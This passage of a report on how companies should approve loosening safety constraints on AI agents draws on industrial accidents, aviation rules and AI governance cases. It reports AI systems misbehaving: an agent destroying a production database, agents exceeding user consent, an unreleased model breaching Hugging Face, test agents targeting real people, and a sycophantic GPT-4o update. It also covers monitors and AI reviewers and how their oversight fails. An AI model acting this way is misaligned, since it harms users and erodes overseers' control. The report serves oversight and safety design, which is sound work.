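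Repeated attempts could also make the gate less reliable. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, calls a gate sound at level δ if it accepts an unacceptable system with probability at most δ, but that guarantee covers only one test. A change with no real effect has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing the improvement condition by luck, so a team that submitted 40 such changes could expect one to pass. The limit on r would catch some of the harmful ones, but a company should still test a resubmitted request on fresh cases.

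### Evidence for the database request

For the database request, the company needs to see what the agent does with its new permission. The 300 past migrations cannot show this because engineers ran them. For each migration, the company could restore a copy of production as it was beforehand, let the agent run the script on that copy, and check the result.

This requires saved states of a large database, which could be expensive to store as full copies. *BranchBench* (2026) describes database branches, separate, changeable versions that share unchanged data with the original. It also found that heavy use by agents strains existing systems. Another option is to rebuild the state from logs. Zhao and colleagues did this for a simulated airline's booking database by replaying the recorded writes. They predicted a harm rate of 49.75 percent under a retry gate, and the live rate was 49.83 percent.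 Only the agent's calls changed the database in that simulation. The company would also have to replay its customers' writes and run a realistic load of other queries to reveal harmful locks.

The company should also start some reruns in the middle of a failure, because very few scripts may stop halfway by chance. It can stop scripts deliberately at different points and see whether the agent undoes the change, runs the script again or writes its own repair. Boeing similarly tested the 777 by flying it on one engine.

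The agent may also run the right script on the wrong database. Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production database with a test one and destroyed it, and that backups recovered only part of the data. Passing on the test copy does not protect against this. The reruns should therefore give the agent access to harmless copies of several databases with similar names, and any write to the wrong one should count as harm.

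How much of the old logs the company can reuse also depends on how the agent learns of its permission. If the company rewrites the standing instructions to say that the agent may run tested migrations, the agent reads something new from its first step. The old logs then no longer show how it would behave at any point, and the company needs complete new runs. The company could instead leave the instructions unchanged and have the harness grant permission when a migration passes its tests. The logs would still be valid up to that point, and the reruns could start there.

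Rerunning old migrations could greatly shorten the 75-week wait for 1,500 clean migrations, because the company can do many reruns at once. But running each of the 300 old migrations five times would not give 1,500 independent trials, so the company would also need new tasks, especially the kinds that engineers have been keeping for themselves.

The company also has to relabel its past cases, for the same reason as the lender. Under the ban, every production write by the agent counts as a violation, so any relaxation would fail if judged by that standard. Suppose engineers review 1,000 past scripts and judge that 900 were safe to run and 100 were harmful. The ban was right to block only those 100. A proposed rule that would have allowed 850 of the safe scripts and 1 of the harmful ones reduces unnecessary refusals, but it gets 1 percent of the previously correct cases wrong. The company would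 reject it under Akhtyamov's limit of 0.5 percent.

If the rule had allowed none of the 100 harmful scripts, it would pass, but by the rule of three, the true rate at which it allows harmful scripts could still be as high as 3 percent. Akhtyamov's condition on r doesn't account for chance, which matters little with thousands of cases but a lot with 100. To bring the upper bound down to 0.5 percent, the company would need about 600 harmful scripts. It could create them by inserting faults into safe scripts, though these faults may be easier to catch than the agent's own.

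Counting every harmful script equally is also too crude for this decision. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it loosened a constraint on its own coding agent. On several plans, it switched the default to a mode that no longer asks the user to approve each action. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions for harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file that the user can restore scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm scores 10. Anthropic reports that the new mode led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The sessions came from ordinary use, so differences between the people or tasks in each mode may explain part of the result. The database company could use a similar scale and set a separate limit for serious damage, so that many harmless successes cannot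 outweigh one lost table.

Zhao and colleagues fixed their definition of harm and their margin before reading the results, because a company could otherwise choose ones that favour approval. The database company should do the same. It should also be careful about borrowing their figures, because their agents used models with 14 and 27 billion parameters, all from one family, and none was trying to evade oversight. The argument that a log without refusals cannot show how an agent responds to one applies to any model, but the accuracy of the reruns might differ for other models.

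If the reruns go well, the company can compare the old and new rules on current work. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that first runs a new policy in shadow mode, where it evaluates real traffic without affecting any decision, and then enforces it on a limited share of traffic. If the new rule relaxes a constraint, shadow mode would show how often the agent would use the new permission and on which tables. The company can learn what happens after the agent uses the permission only from the reruns and the supervised trial, because in shadow mode the agent would still have to hand every script to an engineer under the old rule.

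## Who may approve, and how approval goes wrong

Before a request arrives, a company should settle who will decide whether the test results are good enough. At Flixborough, the managers who approved the bypass pipe also wanted the plant running again.

### Matching the approver to the risk

After the accidents at Anacortes and Baltimore, CSB (2001) recommended that companies authorize changes "at a level commensurate with risks and hazards". A plant might let a shift supervisor approve a new alarm label but require the site manager to approve the removal of a relief valve. CSB also found that neither crew faced an emergency before the accident, so both had time to ask someone more senior or better informed.

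Seniority alone would not have helped much at Anacortes. The supervisor who approved the plan was among the six people killed, so he presumably did not think the risk was large. A site manager who knew no more about how coke cools would probably have made the same decision. CSB lists specialist expertise as a separate recommendation. An approval procedure needs to specify who decides and whose calculation that person must see first.

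American airlines have to assign this authority in advance, though Part 5 in the eCFR lets them specify levels of management rather than individual managers. The accountable executive must be one person, who controls the money and staff that operations require. The safer option often costs more, and an executive who controls the budget can't blame someone else for refusing to pay for it. Part 5 doesn't require an organization to specify levels of management if a single pilot does all the work. A start-up with one engineer and a coding agent is in much the same position, with nobody else to assign approval to, and would have to get its second opinion from outside.

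By analogy, a company could choose the approver for an agent's new permission by the worst loss the permission makes possible. Expected harm is a poor basis because the team making the request usually supplies the probability. A team in a hurry could estimate the chance of damage at 1 in 1,000 when 1 in 100 would be realistic, and so send its request to a more junior manager. The team would find it harder to argue that losing a customer table costs $500 when it costs $50,000. The length of the edit is also a poor basis, since deleting the word "not" from an agent's instructions can lift a ban.

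### Approving the argument for a change

The European Union's air traffic rule, Regulation 2017/373, is designed for a regulator that cannot examine every change. A provider of air traffic services must notify its national authority of every planned change to the equipment, procedures and staffing it uses to deliver them. The authority then chooses which changes to review, based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the safety argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. The provider handles the rest under its own procedures, which the authority has approved beforehand. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material*, drafted to accompany the rule, includes a model for selecting changes by risk and a register of notified changes.

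When the authority reviews a change, it approves or rejects the safety argument, a written case with evidence that the service will meet and keep meeting stated safety criteria after the change. The provider can't put the change into service until the authority accepts the argument. But the authority does not approve the change itself. The provider decides whether to go ahead and remains responsible for the result.

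A company with many agents and a small safety group could work the same way. Teams would notify the group of every relaxation, and the group would review only the severe or unfamiliar ones. The first request to let any agent write to production would be both. Its argument might read:

The claim is that the agent will cause damage in fewer than 1 in 500 runs and that no accident will cost more than $10,000. The evidence is that the agent completed 1,500 varied test runs without damage and that the undo worked on a busy table. The assumptions are that the test copy is less than 24 hours old, the script is identical to the one that passed, and the model is the version we tested.

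If the company adopts a new version of the model, the last assumption becomes false and the approval no longer covers the agent, even if nobody has formally withdrawn it. If a manager had signed only "the agent may run tested migrations", the permission would still apply after the model changed.

The weakness of this approach is that a reviewer mainly learns about the hazards the writer thought of. Boeing's analysis of MCAS covered the high-speed version, and a reviewer who read only that analysis would not have known that the software had changed. A register of notified changes helps because the reviewer can compare the argument with a list of what has been altered.

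### An edit that bypassed review at xAI

xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok, already had a review process for changes to Grok's instructions when somebody bypassed it in May 2025. Early on 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. In a statement the next day, xAI explained that someone had made an unauthorized change to the instructions, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had circumvented the company's code review. xAI did not identify the person responsible.

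It was at least the second such edit that year. In February, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for confirmation.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad change after it takes effect. Only the checks could stop one before it goes live, and xAI gave no details of how they would work.

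xAI did publish the instructions. But in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI traced the cause to an update in the code that fed instructions to the bot. The update was live for 16 hours. It made Grok likely to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI did not call this update unauthorized, and it did not say whether anyone had reviewed it. If someone had, the review failed to catch the problem. If nobody had, the new checks apparently covered the text of the instructions but not the code that assembled them.

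The May edit shows why a written approval rule is not enough. Anyone who can edit the live instructions without anyone else can, in practice, approve their own changes. The company's systems must reject any edit that a second person has not approved.

### A release despite testers' doubts at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI followed its usual release process for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but still had to withdraw it. The update made the model flatter users, endorse bad ideas and validate their anger. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

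According to an account OpenAI published on 2 May, its decision-makers knew that the update had done well on automated tests and that users in a small live trial seemed to like it. They also knew that some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It therefore had to weigh good test and trial results against the testers' vague unease, and it released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

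The cause OpenAI described would be familiar to anyone who has reviewed changes at a chemical plant. The update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Nobody had recorded that the main signal was acting as a safeguard, so nobody asked what would happen if it weakened.

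Testers probably have doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. But OpenAI had not decided in advance how much its testers' objections should count. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the live trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, and in August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 had reduced sycophantic replies in such a test from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent.

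A sycophancy test makes the next decision easier, but it covers only the fault OpenAI already knows about. For an unfamiliar fault, the approvers will again depend on people who notice the problem and can get them to listen. It is unclear how well people at OpenAI can now do this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

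### Who can rewrite a developer's safety framework

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the tests and safeguards they apply to their most capable models. A developer that finds a safeguard too burdensome can change the framework, so approval of that change matters at least as much as approval of any single release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the clearest procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The Trust can therefore advise against a change but can't block it. It has more power over the smaller matter of selecting outside reviewers, which requires its approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets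 the policy, approves relevant releases and receives reports of breaches, although staff can report them to someone else.

The policy shows how large an approved change can be. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. The third version, in force since February 2026, turns much of this into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. That part of the change is a relaxation under the definition in the first section. Anthropic recorded its technical basis, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The third version also added duties, such as publishing regular reports on risk, but these do not cancel the relaxation.

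Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and version 3.4 was still current on 2 December. It posts each version with a marked-up comparison to the previous one, so outsiders can check every edit for relaxations, but only after the board has approved it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders, recommends safeguards for each model. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Proposed changes to the framework itself go through the same process, so the executives who decide on releases also decide on the rules for them.

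OpenAI is now rewriting this framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the decision in August, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, disclosed early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the framework's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level under the existing framework. The breach is a good reason to revise the framework, but people who revise it with a finished product waiting also know which wording would let that product through. OpenAI could reduce this concern by keeping the old rules for Astra and applying the new ones only to later models.

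Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a company governance body judges whether the safety case for a dangerous model is adequate before general release. This resembles the European practice of approving arguments, but that version does not name a person or board that must approve changes to the framework itself.

State laws require developers to explain such changes but not to get anyone's approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If a developer materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same requirement. Because these laws bind developers to their own frameworks, a developer can avoid violating a promise by rewriting it first,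 and the published justification is then the main check. Anthropic has committed to a stricter deadline, publishing each new version no later than the day it takes effect.

The laws may also not cover the documents that matter most. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its internal practice. A developer could arguably loosen its voluntary policy without having to justify the change under state law, as long as its compliance document stayed the same.

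### Outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's policy also requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether each report is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Trust, whose approval is required only if a major part of the report's case is that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create.

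In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

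This disagreement over the reasons matters to anyone relying on Anthropic's conclusion, because safeguards might still work on the next model, but a model's limitations may disappear when a more capable one replaces it. An approver who recorded only "risk: low" would not know that the judgement needed repeating.

The terms of the review limited its independence. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. The review appeared on 20 October, about two months after the report, which was too late to influence the decision it examined, though it could still influence later ones.

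METR had better access in November, but readers could see less of the evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR is evidently willing to criticize a company that gives it access, but readers have to trust its interpretation of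 evidence they cannot check.

Anthropic's policy sets stricter terms for the outside reviews it requires. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. But the policy requires such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that can automate AI research to a specified degree, or when the Trust asks for one. OpenAI is trying a different arrangement in which staff from METR and three other organizations work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes. Assessors who work inside a company can see much more, but they may become less willing to criticize people they work with every day.

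### Approval fatigue

Users of coding agents have to decide on requests for approval far more often than any board or regulator does. By default, many agents have asked the user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of these requests. A later figure from Anthropic is 97 percent. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading them.

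Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk. That could partly explain the low overall refusal rate, but it explains the decline over a session less well.

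Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do. An engineer asked to approve "run migration 214" would have the same problem.

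Asking about more actions can even make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session, and one dangerous request falls in each half. If the user reviews them all, and catches 17 percent of dangerous requests in the first half and 5 percent in the second, the expected number caught is

0.17 + 0.05 = 0.22.

Now suppose a filter passes on only 20 requests and catches each dangerous one with a probability of 0.9. The user now sees every request while still fresh, so the expected number caught is

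2 × 0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0.31.

The user reviews a fifth as many requests and catches about 40 percent more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of a tiring reviewer, though it did not test the model on people. In both invented cases, most of the dangerous requests still get through.

#### Fewer questions

One remedy is to confine the agent to a sandbox, where it can act without asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut approval prompts by 84 percent. A sandbox works only if it is set up correctly, and it does not help with actions meant to change something outside it, such as a production database.

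Another option is to let users write rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action themselves, one left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and one set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on each action and 14.5 points lower than with the AI reviewer.

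The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when prompted. If a company answers every difficult request with "the agent may do it if an engineer approves", its engineers could likewise end up approving actions the company doesn't want.

People seem to review a whole plan more carefully than a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests for single actions. Users may reject a plan because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous, so the figures don't measure how well people spot danger. Still, they support reviewing a standing permission once, carefully, over approving each use of it. That review can also become careless if a company sends too many requests to one manager.

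Experience may also change how people supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often turn on automatic approval but also interrupt the agent more. They may be watching the work overall instead of answering each prompt. This is reasonable for edits to a local file, which the user can undo, but an interruption may come too late to save a production database table.

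#### AI reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most user approvals with review by a second AI model, which can block an action. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

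The AI reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and did no worse as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison itself, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The reviewer did less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far during actual work. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the database company, an AI reviewer could take "get the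 new release out today" as permission to run a migration. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes attempts by agents to run migrations on a production database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

An AI reviewer is well suited to checking thousands of commands against limits that people have already set. It should not decide whether to loosen those limits, because it would have to judge whether someone has consented to the change, and it tends to get this wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal, so whoever refuses an action should also block other ways of achieving the same result.

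### Independence, expertise and speed

The people who know most about a change usually want it to happen. The database team knows its scripts best, but it has a motive to approve the change because it spends hours running them by hand. An outsider has no such motive but depends on what the team provides, much as METR's reviewers depended on Anthropic's report. Making either the sole approver would be a mistake. The company can have experts check the facts and leave the decision to someone who doesn't gain from quick approval.

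This takes longer, which creates its own risks. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. A company can set a deadline for each decision, perhaps five working days, and pass overdue requests to a more senior manager. Silence should never count as approval, because requests would then be approved when an overloaded approver had no time to read them.

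Adding more approvers does not reliably make a decision safer, because each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. At the Torrance refinery, managers signed an exception one after another without meeting to discuss it. Giving each approver a specific question to answer is better.

### Approvers for the database request

In the database company, the roles could be divided as follows.

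| Person | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the requesting team | Writes the argument and cannot approve it | The team saves time if the answer is yes |
| Database administrator | Confirms that the tests, undo and time limits work | She understands locks and backups |
| Owner of the billing system | Checks that the test copy includes billing and can object | The agent's first bad script broke billing |
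| Head of operations | Approves if the worst loss is $10,000 or less | He answers for outages and gains little from faster releases |
| Chief technology officer | Approves larger or irreversible risks, and settles disputes | She is the accountable executive and controls the budget |

If the undo has worked in tests on a busy table, the worst loss is $10,000 and the head of operations can decide. Otherwise, the worst loss is $50,000 and the request goes to the chief technology officer. She can also pay to build the undo, while the head of operations may not have the budget. Each needs a named deputy, because Flixborough had no works engineer when it needed one.

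The head of operations must answer every objection in writing before he approves a change. Suppose the administrator tells him that some scripts "feel wrong" but can't say why. He could ask for another week of tests on the kind of script that worries her, or explain why he is going ahead. Either way, he has to address her doubt even if the average results are good, and it is on record if something later goes wrong.

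The company should also ensure that no one person can grant the permission. The administrator can change the agent's login, but the system should accept the change only if it matches a request that the head of operations has approved. The same rule should apply to changes to the agent's instructions and the code that assembles them.

After that, no one should have to approve each migration, because an engineer who gets 20 a week would soon approve them without reading them. The automatic checks can confirm that the test copy is fresh, the file is unchanged and the tables are on the permitted list, and send a migration to a person only if one fails. The engineer on duty can withdraw the permission at any time without asking, but the head of operations must approve it again before it is restored.

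## Temporary exceptions and their expiry

Companies sometimes need to set a safety rule aside for a few hours or days, usually for a repair or a test. Process engineers call a written, approved exception of this kind a variance. A variance can outlast the conditions that made it safe, which led to an explosion at a California refinery in 2015.

### The explosion at Torrance

ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, near Los Angeles, had a unit that used hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into petrol. The catalyst circulated between a reactor, where it met the oil, and a regenerator, where air burned off its carbon deposits. Exhaust gas from the regenerator drove a turbine called an expander, then passed through an electrostatic precipitator, which removed dust with charged plates. The plates sparked in normal use, so oil vapour had to be kept away from them.

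On 16 February 2015 the expander vibrated so badly that the control system put the unit on standby. According to CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), the precipitator stayed on and oil remained in the main column, the tower that separates the reactor's products. Two barriers were meant to keep the oil away from the air. One was a plug of catalyst on top of a closed slide valve between the reactor and the regenerator. The other was steam, which kept the pressure in the reactor above that in the main column.

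The expander would not restart, and managers wanted someone to look inside. Before that, refinery rules normally required workers to block the connecting pipes with solid metal plates, but the workers could not fit a plate at the inlet without removing a section of pipe.

The refinery had faced the same problem in 2012, when its engineers wrote a variance that let workers rely on closed valves at the inlet. The engineers agreed among themselves that the job needed both the steam and the catalyst plug. But the variance required the slide valve to be closed without also requiring catalyst to have collected on top of it. It also set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour, a figure nobody had calculated, though the job was completed safely.

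In 2015, staff who remembered that job decided to reuse the variance. One manager asked five others, one at a time, to approve it. None of them considered whether the unit was in the same condition as before. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Finds Multiple Safety Deficiencies* (2016) adds that ExxonMobil did no MOC review.

The slide valve had changed most. Over six years, abrasive catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches of it, although ExxonMobil's own documents were based on an overhaul every four to five years. The refinery had tested the valve by partly closing it, which showed that it could move but not that it could seal.

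On the morning of 18 February, steam that had leaked through the slide valve was escaping from the expander's open outlet, and the workers who were supposed to fit a plate there stayed back. A manager wrote in meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The managers knew about the leak but continued the work. To let the workers reach the outlet, a supervisor had the main steam flow cut from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour. Pressure in the reactor fell below the pressure in the main column, and oil vapour flowed back through the worn valve to the precipitator, which exploded at 8:48.

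Four contractors were hurt while running away and needed first aid. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, and 333,000 people lived within three miles of the refinery. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California's motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

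### Why the written conditions were not enough

CSB compared plant data from the two jobs.

| Condition | In the variance? | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide valve closed | Yes | Closed | Closed, but badly worn |
| Main steam flow | Yes, at least 2,000 pounds an hour | About 7,000 | About 7,500 |
| Catalyst on top of the valve | No | Present | Absent |
| Pressure in the main column | No | About 4 psi | 9 to 10 psi |

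On the morning of the explosion, the unit met both of the variance's written conditions. The valve was in the closed position, and there was slightly more steam than in 2012. But the catalyst plug was missing, and a leaking heat exchanger had roughly doubled the pressure that the steam had to hold back.

According to CSB, a company should verify that the conditions, activities and technical assumptions behind a saved exception's original approval still hold before reusing it. It can do this only if someone wrote them down, preferably as measurements of the safeguard itself. CSB suggests measuring the pressure difference between the reactor and the main column, because a steam flow that is sufficient one year may be too low in another. The refinery already had an instrument that could reveal the catalyst plug. Engineers used it in 2012, but managers did not look at it in 2015.

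The old approval also discouraged questions. One operator told the CSB he had asked whether the steam flow should be much higher than 2,000 pounds an hour, and his supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

ExxonMobil has since changed its rules so that a team including an engineer, an hourly operator and a safety specialist must discuss each variance together before the production manager approves it, according to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021). The operator's question would more likely have been considered in such a meeting.

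An expiry date would have helped too. If the variance had ended with the 2012 job, the managers would have had to write a new one, and someone might have asked where the figure of 2,000 came from. But a date would not have dealt with the leak, which the managers discovered after work had started. The variance also needed a condition that stopped the job as soon as the catalyst plug was missing.

### Deadlines set before anything breaks

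Airlines may fly with some equipment broken, but only for a limited time. The FAA approves a master minimum equipment list for each type of aircraft, which names the items that may be out of order and the precautions each one requires. An airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser. Each item belongs to a category with a repair deadline:

- **A:** the period stated for that item
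- **B:** 3 days
- **C:** 10 days
- **D:** 120 days

The repair period starts the day after the crew records the fault, so an airline must repair a category B fault recorded on Monday by the end of Thursday. The FAA can authorize an airline to extend the deadlines for categories B and C, but not for A or D. The crew must also consider how several faults might combine, since two items that are each safe to fly without may be backups for each other.

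These deadlines are useful because specialists set them in advance, when no passengers are waiting. The managers at Torrance, by contrast, decided how far to depart from the rules while the unit stood idle. A company with AI agents could list in advance the constraints that staff may lift temporarily, the maximum period for each, and the constraints that nobody may lift without a full review.

### Bypassed interlocks

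An interlock is a device that automatically stops a process, or keeps it from starting, when conditions are unsafe. Technicians sometimes have to bypass one to test or repair it while the plant runs. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, allows the plant to keep running only if compensating measures give enough protection during the bypass. For example, an operator might watch the pressure gauge throughout the repair, ready to shut the process down by hand. Plants also set a time limit on the bypass.

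A short calculation shows why the limit matters. Suppose an interlock normally fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and that technicians bypass it for a fraction f of the year. Its average probability of failure over the year is

f + (1 − f) × 0.01.

An eight-hour bypass raises this figure only from 0.01 to 0.011. If the technicians forget to remove the bypass for 30 days, it rises to 0.091, about nine times the normal figure. If an operator watches the gauge during those 30 days and misses 1 dangerous reading in 10, the figure would be 0.017. But nobody can watch a gauge attentively for a month, so the compensating measure works only for a short time.

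The yearly average also understates the risk during the bypass. For those eight hours the plant has no interlock, so a failure is 100 times as likely as usual without the operator and 10 times as likely with the operator.

### Emergencies

Sometimes waiting for approval is more dangerous than acting. American pilots may break any flight rule as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. The rule for nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.54(x), is narrower. Staff may depart from the plant's licence if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate action the licence allows. A licensed senior operator or someone more senior must approve the departure beforehand, and the plant must notify the regulator within an hour if the departure is from its technical specifications.

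The nuclear rule would suit an agent's constraints better, because it still requires a second judgement before anyone acts. Suppose a faulty table locks customers out at three in the morning, and the repair script has not passed on the test copy. The engineer on duty could ask a senior colleague to let the agent run that one script while the engineer watches. The permission would end after the run or after an hour, whichever came first. The normal approvers would review the decision the next day, in line with Clarke's advice to return to the usual process within about 24 hours. The permission has to end even if the review is late, because otherwise people could keep it by postponing the review.

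A company also has to define an emergency narrowly. The Torrance refinery was losing production, but the idle unit posed no danger that required opening the expander that week. The CSB found that ExxonMobil kept the unit on standby partly because restarting from a full shutdown takes longer. ExxonMobil also had a legitimate concern that a full shutdown could create greater hazards, but it did not compare those hazards with the risk of relying on steam alone.

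### Safeguard settings in AI testing

AI testers often switch safeguards off. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work in conditions like a capable human attacker's. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking, because these would have hidden what the models could do.

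These were good reasons for a short experiment, but the settings had become routine. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI stopped the exercise after its security team found that agents had targeted real people and organizations.

As at Torrance, an old judgement remained in use after the conditions behind it had changed. But at Torrance, a manager had at least to bring the variance to his colleagues. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time, so nobody had to request it again when a stronger model arrived. AISI had also removed two safeguards at once without designing a compensating measure for the exercise. Its general security monitoring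 raised the alarm, but nothing was monitoring the runs to block actions outside the test.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, so each exception ends with the evaluation that needed it. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set a default of no internet access for cyber evaluations run by Anthropic or its outside partners. Testers should verify the configuration before every evaluation, a precaution added after a partner's test environments had internet access by mistake. If an outside evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope, so the exception depends on a working compensating measure.

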